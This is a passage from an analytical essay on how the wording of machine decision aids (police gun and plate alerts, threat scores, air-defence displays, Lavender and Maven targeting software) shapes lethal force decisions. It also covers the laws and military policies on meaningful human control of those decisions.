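| None | 28% | 100% |
| Appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

The update contained no instruction, and the word "appears" indicated some doubt. It still raised the rate of mistaken shootings by 34 percentage points, so about one in three officers shot a man with a phone because of it. A description can therefore work like an order to shoot, at least for officers who must react to a sudden movement. The experiment didn't test an order such as "shoot", so it can't show whether one would have done more harm.

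Some increase was reasonable, because a man reported to have a gun is more likely to be drawing one when his hand leaves his pocket. But accurate reports of a gun led to no additional correct shootings, since every officer shot the armed man regardless of what they had been told. The reports may have led officers to shoot sooner. Taylor had the impression that officers told about a phone shot much later when the man drew a gun, a delay that could get them killed on the street, but the published account gives no times.

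The percentages probably don't carry over to real encounters. The man in the video moved in a way that looked like an attack, and more than a quarter of the officers shot him when he was holding a phone, even without a misleading update. Each combination of message and object also had only about 50 officers. But the difference between the groups is large and in the same direction as in Johnson's button-pressing experiments, where false reports of a weapon also led officers to shoot more unarmed men.

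The bottom row of the table may matter most for gun detectors. A correct report of a phone cut mistaken shootings from 28% to 6%, but a detector that searches only for guns can't make that report. It can only send messages like those in the top row. An aid that also recognised phones, wallets and empty hands might prevent more mistaken shootings than a better gun detector would. It would need to be very accurate, because an officer who trusted a false report of a phone might react too slowly to a gun.

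Taylor thinks it is unrealistic to expect dispatchers to withhold reports of weapons or officers to ignore them. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), he instead proposes choosing tactics that give officers more time where possible. For example, an officer behind a car can wait to see what the person pulls from their pocket.

### Threat scores for people and addresses

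A camera alert concerns something visible, but Beware, a program made by the company Intrado, rated people and addresses by searching arrest reports, property records, commercial databases and social media posts. Each rating was green, yellow or red. In January 2016, The Washington Post described how police in Fresno, California, used the program during emergency calls. Intrado treated the method as a trade secret, so the police did not know how the program calculated its ratings.

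At a public hearing, city councillor Clinton Olivier asked the police chief to look up his rating. He was rated green, but his house was rated yellow, possibly because of a previous occupant. He objected that officers would treat whoever came out of the house as if that person were rated yellow. An officer at the door cannot correct such an error, because the colour doesn't show that it is based on someone who moved out years ago. "A resident had a firearms conviction in 2009" would be just as short to read out, and the officer could ask whether that resident still lives there.

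The Post also describes a case in which a rating seems to have helped. During a call about a man threatening his former girlfriend, Beware returned a red rating. The man had a firearms conviction and links to a gang, so the police called in a negotiator. He surrendered, and he did have a gun. A high threat rating can thus lead to a more patient response as well as a more violent one, depending on how officers have learned to react to it. But the conviction and gang links would have justified a negotiator even without the colour rating. After objections to the program, Fresno's police chief said the department was working with Intrado to turn off the colour ratings.

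### Armed stops after plate-reader errors

Automatic plate readers photograph number plates, convert them to text and compare the text with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. Their errors should be among the easiest for an officer to catch, because the plate and the car are both in plain view.

In March 2009, a police plate reader in San Francisco misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's car. It was dark, and the officers with the reader could not make out the plate in its photograph. They radioed the reader's number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. That vehicle was a grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The sergeant who stopped her had not compared the whole plate or asked what kind of vehicle to look for. Officers pointed guns at Green and handcuffed her on her knees.

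The dispatcher checked the machine's number against the database, which could not reveal that the number didn't match the car's plate. To the sergeant, the result would have sounded like independent confirmation. A check can only catch a mistake if it goes back to a point before the mistake, which here meant reading the seven characters on the Lexus's license plate.

A correct plate reading can also mislead police. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam's car after a plate-reader alert, drew their guns and made her and four girls, the youngest aged six, lie face down in a car park. Her plate had the same number as a stolen motorcycle's, but the motorcycle was registered in Montana. The city later agreed to pay $1.9 million. Not all mistakes involving plate cameras lead to armed stops. A Colorado woman has sued an officer and the camera company Flock Safety over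 a mistaken criminal summons, according to ABC News' *Woman sues Flock, officer after cameras used in alleged mistaken theft charge* (2026).

Many American police departments treat stopping a stolen car as high-risk and train officers to do it with guns drawn, even though a stolen-vehicle alert does not mention a weapon. An alert reworded as "possible match, check plate and vehicle" would be directive output, because it tells officers to look. If that instruction were wrong, officers would lose a few seconds.

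### "Stop him"

The police shooting of Jean Charles de Menezes in London in 2005 suggests that commands may not avoid these problems of interpretation, even though a command states what to do.

On 21 July 2005, two weeks after suicide bombers had killed 52 people in the city, four men tried to carry out similar attacks, but their bombs failed to explode. The next morning, a surveillance team watched a block of flats linked to one of them, Hussain Osman. De Menezes, a 27-year-old Brazilian electrician, lived in another flat in the block. When he left for work, officers followed him by bus to Stockwell underground station. Their opinions on whether he was Osman were tentative and inconsistent, and they never firmly identified him. But senior officers in the control room came to believe that the team had identified a bomber.

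Commander Cressida Dick, who was in charge, ordered officers to stop de Menezes from getting on a train. The armed officers had arrived late and ran into the station after him. On the train, a surveillance officer grabbed him and held his arms, and two armed officers shot de Menezes, who had no bomb, in the head at close range.

Dick later testified that by "stop" she meant an ordinary police stop, and she had not given the code word that would have authorised a shot to the head. But the armed officers had heard at their briefing that they might face determined suicide bombers. They believed they were chasing one onto a train, where a challenge might give him time to detonate a bomb. In that setting, "stop him" could mean "detain him" or "kill him before he sets it off". The officers who fired said they had acted on what they saw of de Menezes's movements as well as on what they had been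 told. The ambiguous word was only one cause of the shooting, along with the failed identification and the armed team's late arrival. In 2007, a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaching health and safety law in the operation.

The message "Not identified, no bag seen" might have protected de Menezes better than any choice of verb. A designer could easily avoid the word "stop", but a clear command such as "detain him" would still have conveyed the control room's mistaken certainty and hidden the surveillance team's doubts. Armed men would still have gone after someone they believed to be a bomber.

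### Assistants that speak to officers on patrol

An early automated alternative to dispatchers now exists. In 2025, Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, announced a voice assistant for its cameras that translates speech and answers questions about department policy. Neither function involves advice about force. An assistant that could also search police records would come much closer to giving such advice, because an officer walking up to a door could ask about the address and hear "resident flagged as armed" seconds before someone opened it. The situation would resemble Taylor's experiment, but the officer would have less time to think and no human dispatcher to ask where the flag came from.

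Police in Edmonton, Canada, have tried something similar with faces. In December 2025, they began testing Axon cameras that compared passers-by with a watch list of about 7,000 people, including some flagged as violent or as armed and dangerous. During the test, staff reviewed the matches afterwards, and officers on patrol did not receive them. This is a sensible way to measure errors before they can influence an armed officer, but it can't show how officers would behave if told that the person in front of them was "armed and dangerous". Such an alert could also be wrong about who the person is or whether they are armed that day.

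### What early detection offers

The main argument for gun-detecting cameras is that they could give people time. Omnilert says its software can identify a visible gun before anyone fires, so a school can lock its doors and the police can set out sooner. If that works, it gives officers the time Taylor thinks they need. Police who know about a gunman several minutes earlier can plan an approach behind cover instead of meeting him in a doorway.

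There is little public evidence that it works. Councillor Julian Jones said after the Kenwood incident that the district and the police had shown him examples in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes", but the joint statement described none of them. Some of the thousands of alerts may have been for real guns, but the inspector general's figures don't show how many were, or whether anyone would have been hurt without the warning.

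There is also evidence that gun-detection systems can miss guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but did not detect the gun before the shooting began. The student blames undisclosed limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of the weapon is visible. These claims are unproven, but a camera can't detect a gun that stays in a bag until the first shot.

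Detecting hidden guns is harder still. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a system that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. It kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, and the school switched it off, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the system was "not near" that. The maker, CurvePoint, replied that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, which is fair. A school can discover false alarms safely if it tests a detector without sending the alerts to armed police.

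Price is unlikely to settle whether the cameras are worthwhile. Baltimore County budgeted $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring, or about $5 per student, and preventing even one shooting would justify many times that amount. The greater concern is the risk of sending armed officers to a child holding a snack. That risk depends mostly on what people do with the time an early alert gives them. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, long enough for the police to phone the district's safety office and learn that the alert had been canceled.

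## Military use: from air defence to target lists

An air-defence crew can't spend six minutes checking an alert when a missile may arrive within one minute. The crew sees its targets only on screens, so it depends on the display far more than a police officer does, who can look at a suspect's hands.

### What the consoles show

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes four flat screens, each 42 inches square, in front of the captain of the USS Vincennes, the ship that shot the plane down. The screens showed aircraft and ships as symbols on a map, with a line for each one's speed and direction. Operators could attach a short label to a symbol. The screens could not show altitude as it changed, so operators read it as digits on small displays at their own consoles. The ship's combat system, Aegis,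 tracked aircraft but could not identify their type.

Patriot's display is also mostly descriptive. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list what a crew could see, including defended areas, hidden terrain and "launch now" intercept points. The intercept points presumably mark where a missile would meet the target if the crew fired at that moment. They are useful mainly to a crew about to fire, though they do not direct it to do so. The slides class all these features as clutter and add that simulators did not train crews for false targets.

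The most important words on such displays are labels like "ballistic missile" or "unknown, assumed enemy". These labels describe an object, and the rules of engagement specify how to respond to it. A label may come from an order rather than a sensor. In 1988, local orders required American ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

### Vincennes: a climbing aircraft and reports of a descent

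On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The inquiry reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. Times are GMT.

| Time | Aegis data on the airliner | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | Radar detects it |
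| 6:50 | Approaching and climbing | Crew members hear reports of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 6:52 | 20 miles, passing 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 6:53:45 | About 15 miles, above 11,000 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin shortly afterwards |
| 6:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet, still climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 6:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

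All 290 people on the airliner died. According to the inquiry, Aegis recorded an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a type of transponder code that both civilian and military aircraft use. This was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, so Kahn and colleagues go further than the inquiry when they describe Aegis as having correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

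The F-14 report probably came from a real signal from another aircraft. To read a transponder, an operator selected an aircraft on the console, which then received signals from a particular area. That area did not move with the aircraft unless the operator moved it. The operator left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, long enough to pick up a military aircraft on the ground.

The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer kept announcing that the aircraft was descending, and by the end was reportedly yelling, while the altitude shown on his own console was rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked by glancing at the console in front of him, but later said of the men making the reports that he "had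 no reason to doubt them".

Another explanation, from the Naval History and Heritage Command's later history *The Fog of War*, is that the airliner's track number changed during the encounter. In this account, Rogers asked about the old number and heard that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a US Navy jet that now had that number. The inquiry had found that no other aircraft shared the airliner's new number, but that doesn't rule out a mix-up over the old one. The later account would also explain why two operators remembered a speed of 445 or 450 knots when Aegis had recorded about 380. If it is right, the crew needed a display that kept each aircraft's number the same.

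Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude had been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. The aircraft was flying towards the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and was close to the range at which a fighter could attack.

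Crowe's argument weakens Vincennes as evidence that crews should obey machines. An aid programmed with the rules in force that day might have recommended "engage" even with the correct altitude. A designer could have added a rule against firing at climbing aircraft in air corridors, but Crowe pointed out that an attacker might use a corridor as cover.

The case for a better description is stronger. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the big screens, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the Navy would modify its displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The TADMUS prototype's altitude graph later addressed the same problem.

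The Vincennes's consoles displayed at least one command, though it concerned how to fire, not whether to. In the last minute or so, the officer coordinating air defence repeatedly got the message "SELECT WEAPON", but he pressed "ENGAGE" or "ASSIGN" at least five times before pressing the button for the right missile. So a two-word command can also fail under stress, at least when the person hasn't practised the response enough.

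### Patriot: a wrong label and an automatic launcher

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews accepted incorrect machine classifications. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, reports that Patriot units fired at two coalition aircraft that the system had classified as attacking missiles. Three crew members aboard the aircraft died.

Hawley describes both shootings. In the first, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

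Commanders then wanted an additional check before any more launches. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired by itself. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor found a US Navy F-18 instead.

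In the de Menezes shooting, "stop" could mean different things to the people who heard it. The order to the Patriot batteries was clear to everyone, but the officer who gave it either did not know or had forgotten how the equipment would respond. Careful wording can't prevent that kind of mistake, so the operator also needs to see what the machine will do next, for example "launcher will fire when ready".

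Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a low error rate could make a large share of Patriot's missile reports false. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine real ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 10,000, it would have reported about four false missiles, and nearly a third of its missile reports would have been wrong. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, and the other nine (82%) were against real missiles, none of which caused any damage. That accuracy might still be good enough if a missed missile could kill hundreds of people.

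The labels "anti-radiation missile" and "ballistic missile" worked like orders to fire, though neither is phrased as a command, because the Army had trained crews to trust the software and the operating procedure was largely automatic. A label such as "possible ballistic missile, seen by one radar" might have given a crew a reason to hesitate. But it would have helped only if the crew could check with somebody else, and the Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars and aircraft.

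The two cases therefore call for different improvements. The Vincennes crew had better evidence on their consoles than in what they heard over their headphones, and a more prominent display might have led them to use it. Patriot crews needed to know how weak the evidence for a label was. An order to fire from either system would have made neither problem easier to notice. *Machine Failing* (2024) nevertheless traces both accidents partly to flaws in how the armed forces develop software. The Vincennes inquiry judged that Aegis had worked as designed, but this is compatible with that argument because the design let an operator attach one aircraft's signal to another aircraft.

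### Lavender and the 20-second review

Analysts who use targeting software seldom face immediate attack, but they may have only seconds for each decision. The best-known example is Lavender, Israel's reported system for scoring people in Gaza.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the Lavender system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army began to rely on the system after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding it right about 90% of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check whether the person was a man. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, cites reporting that operators often treated the system's recommendations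 as if they were human decisions.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers and the military therefore disagree about what the system produced and how carefully people checked it. Unlike interviews and official statements, the software's output and the review records could settle this.

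If the officers' figures are right, a 10% error rate among 37,000 people means about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Checking that each target was male would catch only the women among them, and would miss a male civil defence worker whose phone use resembled a militant's.

The 20-second limit also seems to have been a choice. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in 31 days. An army at war may not have 50 analysts to spare, but then the time limit comes from staffing and the planned number of strikes, not from the people on the list.

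### How a ranked list can work like an order

The Maven Smart System, American targeting software, shows possible targets in boxes and helps users compare weapons. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, describes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, moved potential targets into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude and helped generate and prioritise targets.

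Prioritising targets can have the same effect as recommending them, though it sounds less forceful. Suppose software ranks 500 people by how likely they are to be combatants, and a headquarters wants 100 approved targets by evening. The analysts start at the top. If they reject the person ranked 40th because the evidence is weak, they must replace that person with the one ranked 101st, for whom the software found even less evidence. The quota and the ranking amount to an instruction to approve the top 100 unless there is a strong reason not to.

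The quota also leaves careful analysts less time for each person, because every rejection means they must review someone else. Three analysts working eight hours have 1,440 minutes between them. If they approve everyone, they review 100 people and have 14.4 minutes for each. If they reject a third, they must review 150 people to approve 100, which leaves 9.6 minutes for each.

The ranking can shift an analyst's judgement even without a quota. In Rovira's targeting simulation, mistakes in a ranked list did about as much harm as mistakes in a single recommendation. A list of suggested weapons may add to the pressure, because comparing a bomb with a missile makes sense only after someone has decided to strike. If both appear beside an unconfirmed target, the officer may start considering how to attack instead of whether to attack.

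Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. By that test, a ranked list counts as support, although it may largely determine the outcome. A House draft of the US defence bill avoids this problem by covering systems that "recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

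An army could reduce the effect of ranking by showing nominations in random order within broad bands and putting the evidence against each one next to the evidence for it. It would also have to stop setting a quota for approved targets.

### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran "in just weeks". The statement says they reduced targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region fell "from weeks to hours". The figures may refer to different steps, but neither shows how long a person spent deciding whether to approve a strike.

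If "weeks" means six weeks, 13,000 targets is about 310 a day, or one every five minutes. Many teams work at once, so each target may have received more than five minutes of attention. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This leaves open how well those humans can check what the software gives them.

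On 28 February, at the start of the campaign, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. Critics asked whether AI had selected the school as a target. According to preliminary findings of a US military inquiry, reported by The New York Times in March, American forces hit the school by mistake while attacking a neighbouring naval base. The building had once belonged to the base, and the target data were out of date.

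Those preliminary findings do not establish that AI caused the strike. An analyst working without AI could have made the same mistake with the same data. But software could have contributed, perhaps by ranking the old entry highly or failing to flag signs of a school in newer images. To find out, investigators would need a record of what the software displayed, who looked at it and what else they opened before approving the strike.

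Such records may not exist. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* says that after reports linked AI to American strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. Without records, investigators cannot confirm or rule out that the software was at fault.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in July would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. The check would be useful only if the second source is independent and current. If an AI system mistook a school for a naval building because it was trained on an old map, checking the target against the same map would confirm the mistake, much as the San Francisco dispatcher confirmed the plate reader's mistake.

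On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is about how people use these systems and does not establish what happened in Minab. It fits the laboratory evidence, in which people often followed a machine's mistakes despite having full authority to overrule it. It is also compatible with Cooper's assurance, since a person can make every final decision and still agree with the software almost every time.

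### When the enemy sets the deadline

The military case for faster recommendations is strongest in a saturation attack, when an enemy launches more weapons than defenders can handle one by one. In October 2023, Hamas overwhelmed Israel's Iron Dome air defences by firing thousands of cheap rockets, according to The Conway Daily Sun. During the 2026 war, Iran launched missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf countries every day.

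If a crew detects 40 drones 10 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, the officer in charge has 200 seconds before they arrive, or five seconds for each drone. Describing the drones to the officer one at a time would be useless. A recommendation such as "drone 7 first, use the gun" could save lives and conserve expensive missiles. Stanley calls firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone a losing equation.

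Intercepting the drones in the wrong order is a serious mistake, but it usually kills nobody on the attacking side because the drones are unmanned. The recommendation is much more dangerous if one of the 40 tracks might be an airliner or a friendly jet. An aid could leave any such track out of its recommendations and display it separately for the officer to judge. Judging that track would be a better use of the officer's time than approving 39 obvious interceptions.

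Hawley warns that a large missile attack can overwhelm operators who trust the system too little. But the 2003 war shows the danger of using procedures for a saturation attack when many friendly aircraft are flying. Enemies may also try to provoke that mistake, for example by launching swarms of decoys to push a crew into automatic mode just as its own aircraft return. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that opponents will feed false data to automated systems.

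Sometimes a deadline depends on the judgement that is in doubt. Rogers had less than a minute for his final decision because the aircraft might have been a fighter that would soon be able to attack his ship. If it was an airliner, there was no deadline. He couldn't safely wait to find out, but an aid could at least have separated what was known from what depended on the aircraft's type: "12 miles away, type unconfirmed; in attack range if fighter".

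The three-minute review in Airwars' fictional story has a similar problem. The emergency begins when software translates a text message as "launching soon", but the analyst can't read the original dialect and the duty translator is away. If the translation is wrong, the software has created both the suspicion and the time pressure that prevents anyone from checking the translation.

### When the army sets the deadline

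Military planners also want speed when no missile is in the air. They often describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI provides an advantage in areas including "targeting cycles", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Retired General Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

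These arguments are persuasive for a mobile missile launcher, which may drive away in ten minutes or fire at a city while an analyst spends an hour confirming what it is. They are weaker for a building, which will still be there tomorrow. Planners may have a good military reason to strike hundreds of buildings on the first night, before the enemy can disperse its forces or shoot down the attacking aircraft. But they can compare fixed sites with recent images long before the first aircraft takes off, so the checks need not be rushed.

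Faster software could give people more time to think, but that depends on how many targets commanders demand. Suppose preparing a target takes four hours of staff time, three to search for information and one to check it. If AI reduces the search to seconds, the same staff can handle four times as many targets and still spend an hour checking each one. If commanders demand ten times the original number, the time for each check falls to 24 minutes. At a hundred times, it falls to less than two and a half minutes.

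Summers argues that Western armies can't keep their current form of human oversight at machine speed, and should agree now on which judgements to leave to people. His example is British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split an alliance or turn a neighbouring country against the attackers. Finding the target in seconds instead of days does not speed up the policy adviser's judgement.

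## What law and doctrine on human control require

Most laws and policies on human control address whether a person makes the decision. Very few address the wording of a machine's advice to that person, so an army could put "fire" on a soldier's display and truthfully say that humans make every decision. Some rules still set requirements that a bare command can hardly meet, such as the duty to resolve doubts about who the target is.

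### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in its case against fully autonomous weapons. Later that year it set out what such control requires in an individual attack. The operator must have adequate information, including why the system suggested a particular target. A person must start the attack with a deliberate act, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

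An officer who shoots on the command "fire" has acted deliberately and may have to answer for it, but doesn't know why the system picked out the man. A description such as "Possible handgun, right hand" gives at least part of the reason. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without a clear awareness of the situation, is not control in any substantive sense. The same objection applies to a description if the officer has no time to check it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point to Congress in September 2026. According to Oliverio, she said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" because the person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

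In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more precisely, using two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system, which can include people as well as machines, responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. One relevant fact, which the aid has no data on, is that the officer asked the man for his driving licence. An officer who reads "possible handgun" can still take that request into account, but if the officer has learned to obey "fire" at once, the officer and the aid together no longer respond to it. A command is more compatible with tracking where few reasons matter, as with a ballistic missile heading for a city.

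The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be the operator. A commander who knows the error rates and has approved the threshold for the instruction "fire" could satisfy the condition even if the soldier knows neither. Article 36's list is stricter because it requires the operator to know why the system suggested the target. An army that adopted only the tracing condition could claim meaningful human control even if the soldier using the system knew almost nothing about how it worked.

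The *Statement on Box V* (2026) by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also calls users' functional understanding of a weapon system a key component of meaningful human control. But a soldier can understand how an aid works in general and still learn nothing about the man in view from the instruction "fire".

The United States has resisted the phrase "meaningful human control". It argued in Geneva in 2018 that the aim should be to carry out people's intentions, and that more manual control does not always serve this aim. The argument is fair for missile defence, where slower manual control would let more missiles through. It is less convincing for a decision about whether to kill one person, because an operator can hardly intend to kill an enemy fighter without some grounds for thinking that the person is one.

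### Doubt in the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what soldiers may attack. Many of its main rules are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The three rules most relevant here do not mention the form of advice.

- **Distinction:** attackers may target combatants, military objectives, and civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting.
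- **Precautions:** people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected.
- **Presumption of civilian status:** if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects places such as homes and schools.

The treaty doesn't define doubt as a percentage. When Britain ratified it, the government declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The United States never ratified the treaty, but since 2023 it has instructed commanders in its law of war manual to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. Two conscientious commanders could therefore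 disagree about whether they may attack a man who is 70% likely to be a fighter, but they would need that estimate, or the evidence behind it, to consider the question.

Suppose an aid displays "engage" for 100 men. Half have a calibrated score of 0.95 for being enemy fighters, and the other half have 0.70. On average, 2.5 men in the higher-scoring half and 15 in the lower-scoring half are civilians. An analyst who can see the scores but has time to investigate only 50 men will choose the lower-scoring half, which contains 86% of the expected civilians (15 of 17.5). An analyst who sees only the word "engage" has to choose at random, and the 50 investigations will cover half of the civilians on average.

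The duty to verify falls on the people who plan or decide on the attack, even if the aid applies the presumption itself by displaying "engage" only above 0.99. That threshold would reduce the number of mistakes, but those people may have seen something missing from the model's data. If an analyst watching live video sees a supposed fighter unloading medical supplies, a reason for the score would help the analyst judge whether the sighting casts doubt on the score, but "engage" gives no reason to reassess.

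Descriptions matter more legally in war than in policing. A soldier may lawfully attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, unless the fighter is surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. The label "enemy fighter" therefore comes close to permission to shoot, while the label "handgun" does not permit a police officer to shoot. In war, omitting uncertainty from a label can do almost as much harm as omitting it from a command.

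In 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, took the position that AI should support human decision makers, not replace them, and that people must keep making the judgements the law requires. This permits recommendations in principle, but a recommendation to "fire" is hard to describe as support if the soldier has neither the time nor the evidence to form a separate judgement.

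The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is about weapons that attack without a person's intervention, but one of its examples also applies to decision aids. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but not once it returns to civilian use. A system that had learned to recognise the bus could keep marking it as a target. Unlike "engage", the message "bus, carried troops yesterday" would prompt an officer to ask who is on board today.

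### American and British military policy

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reported that the phrase had never appeared in the department's policy.

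The directive covers some decision aids. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. The category includes systems that point out potential targets to operators or time the shot. A rifle sight that displayed "fire" would presumably count as semi-autonomous. It would not need the special review by senior officials that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons.

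It is less clear whether the directive covers separate software, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The department's dictionary counts equipment related to a weapon as part of the weapon system, so lawyers could argue either way about Maven or a headset not connected to a rifle. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links the steps of an attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

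The directive's interface rule is more relevant to wording. It requires displays to be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by "clearly indicating what actions operators need to perform". Its stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about targets, which they can't do if they learn nothing about the target. The rule therefore makes more sense as one about operating the equipment, though a designer could cite it to defend commands, since no display indicates an action more clearly than "fire". The rule also requires displays to make clear what the system itself will do, as a Patriot message such as "launcher will fire when ready" would have done.

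The policy is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed on 3 September, but on 16 September Oliverio was still citing the 2023 version as the department's policy. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, meaning people can monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. It has no rule on how a system should word its advice.

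In April, the department also approved a targeting doctrine that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. In June, by contrast, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A soldier who obeys a decision aid's instruction to "fire" arguably still has that authority. The House draft would apply more directly to decision aids, because it also covers systems that only influence decisions about force.

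British policy covers decision aids more clearly, because Joint Service Publication 936, the defence ministry's directive on AI, is not limited to weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the directive's standard as "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's 2022 policy *Ambitious, safe, responsible* includes a principle that the relevant people must understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in ways for them to do so. This principle is the closest either country's policy comes to a rule on the form of advice. A soldier would immediately understand "fire" as an instruction but could not understand the judgement behind it from that word alone.

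In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control in Britain's targeting plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether its oversight catches mistakes.

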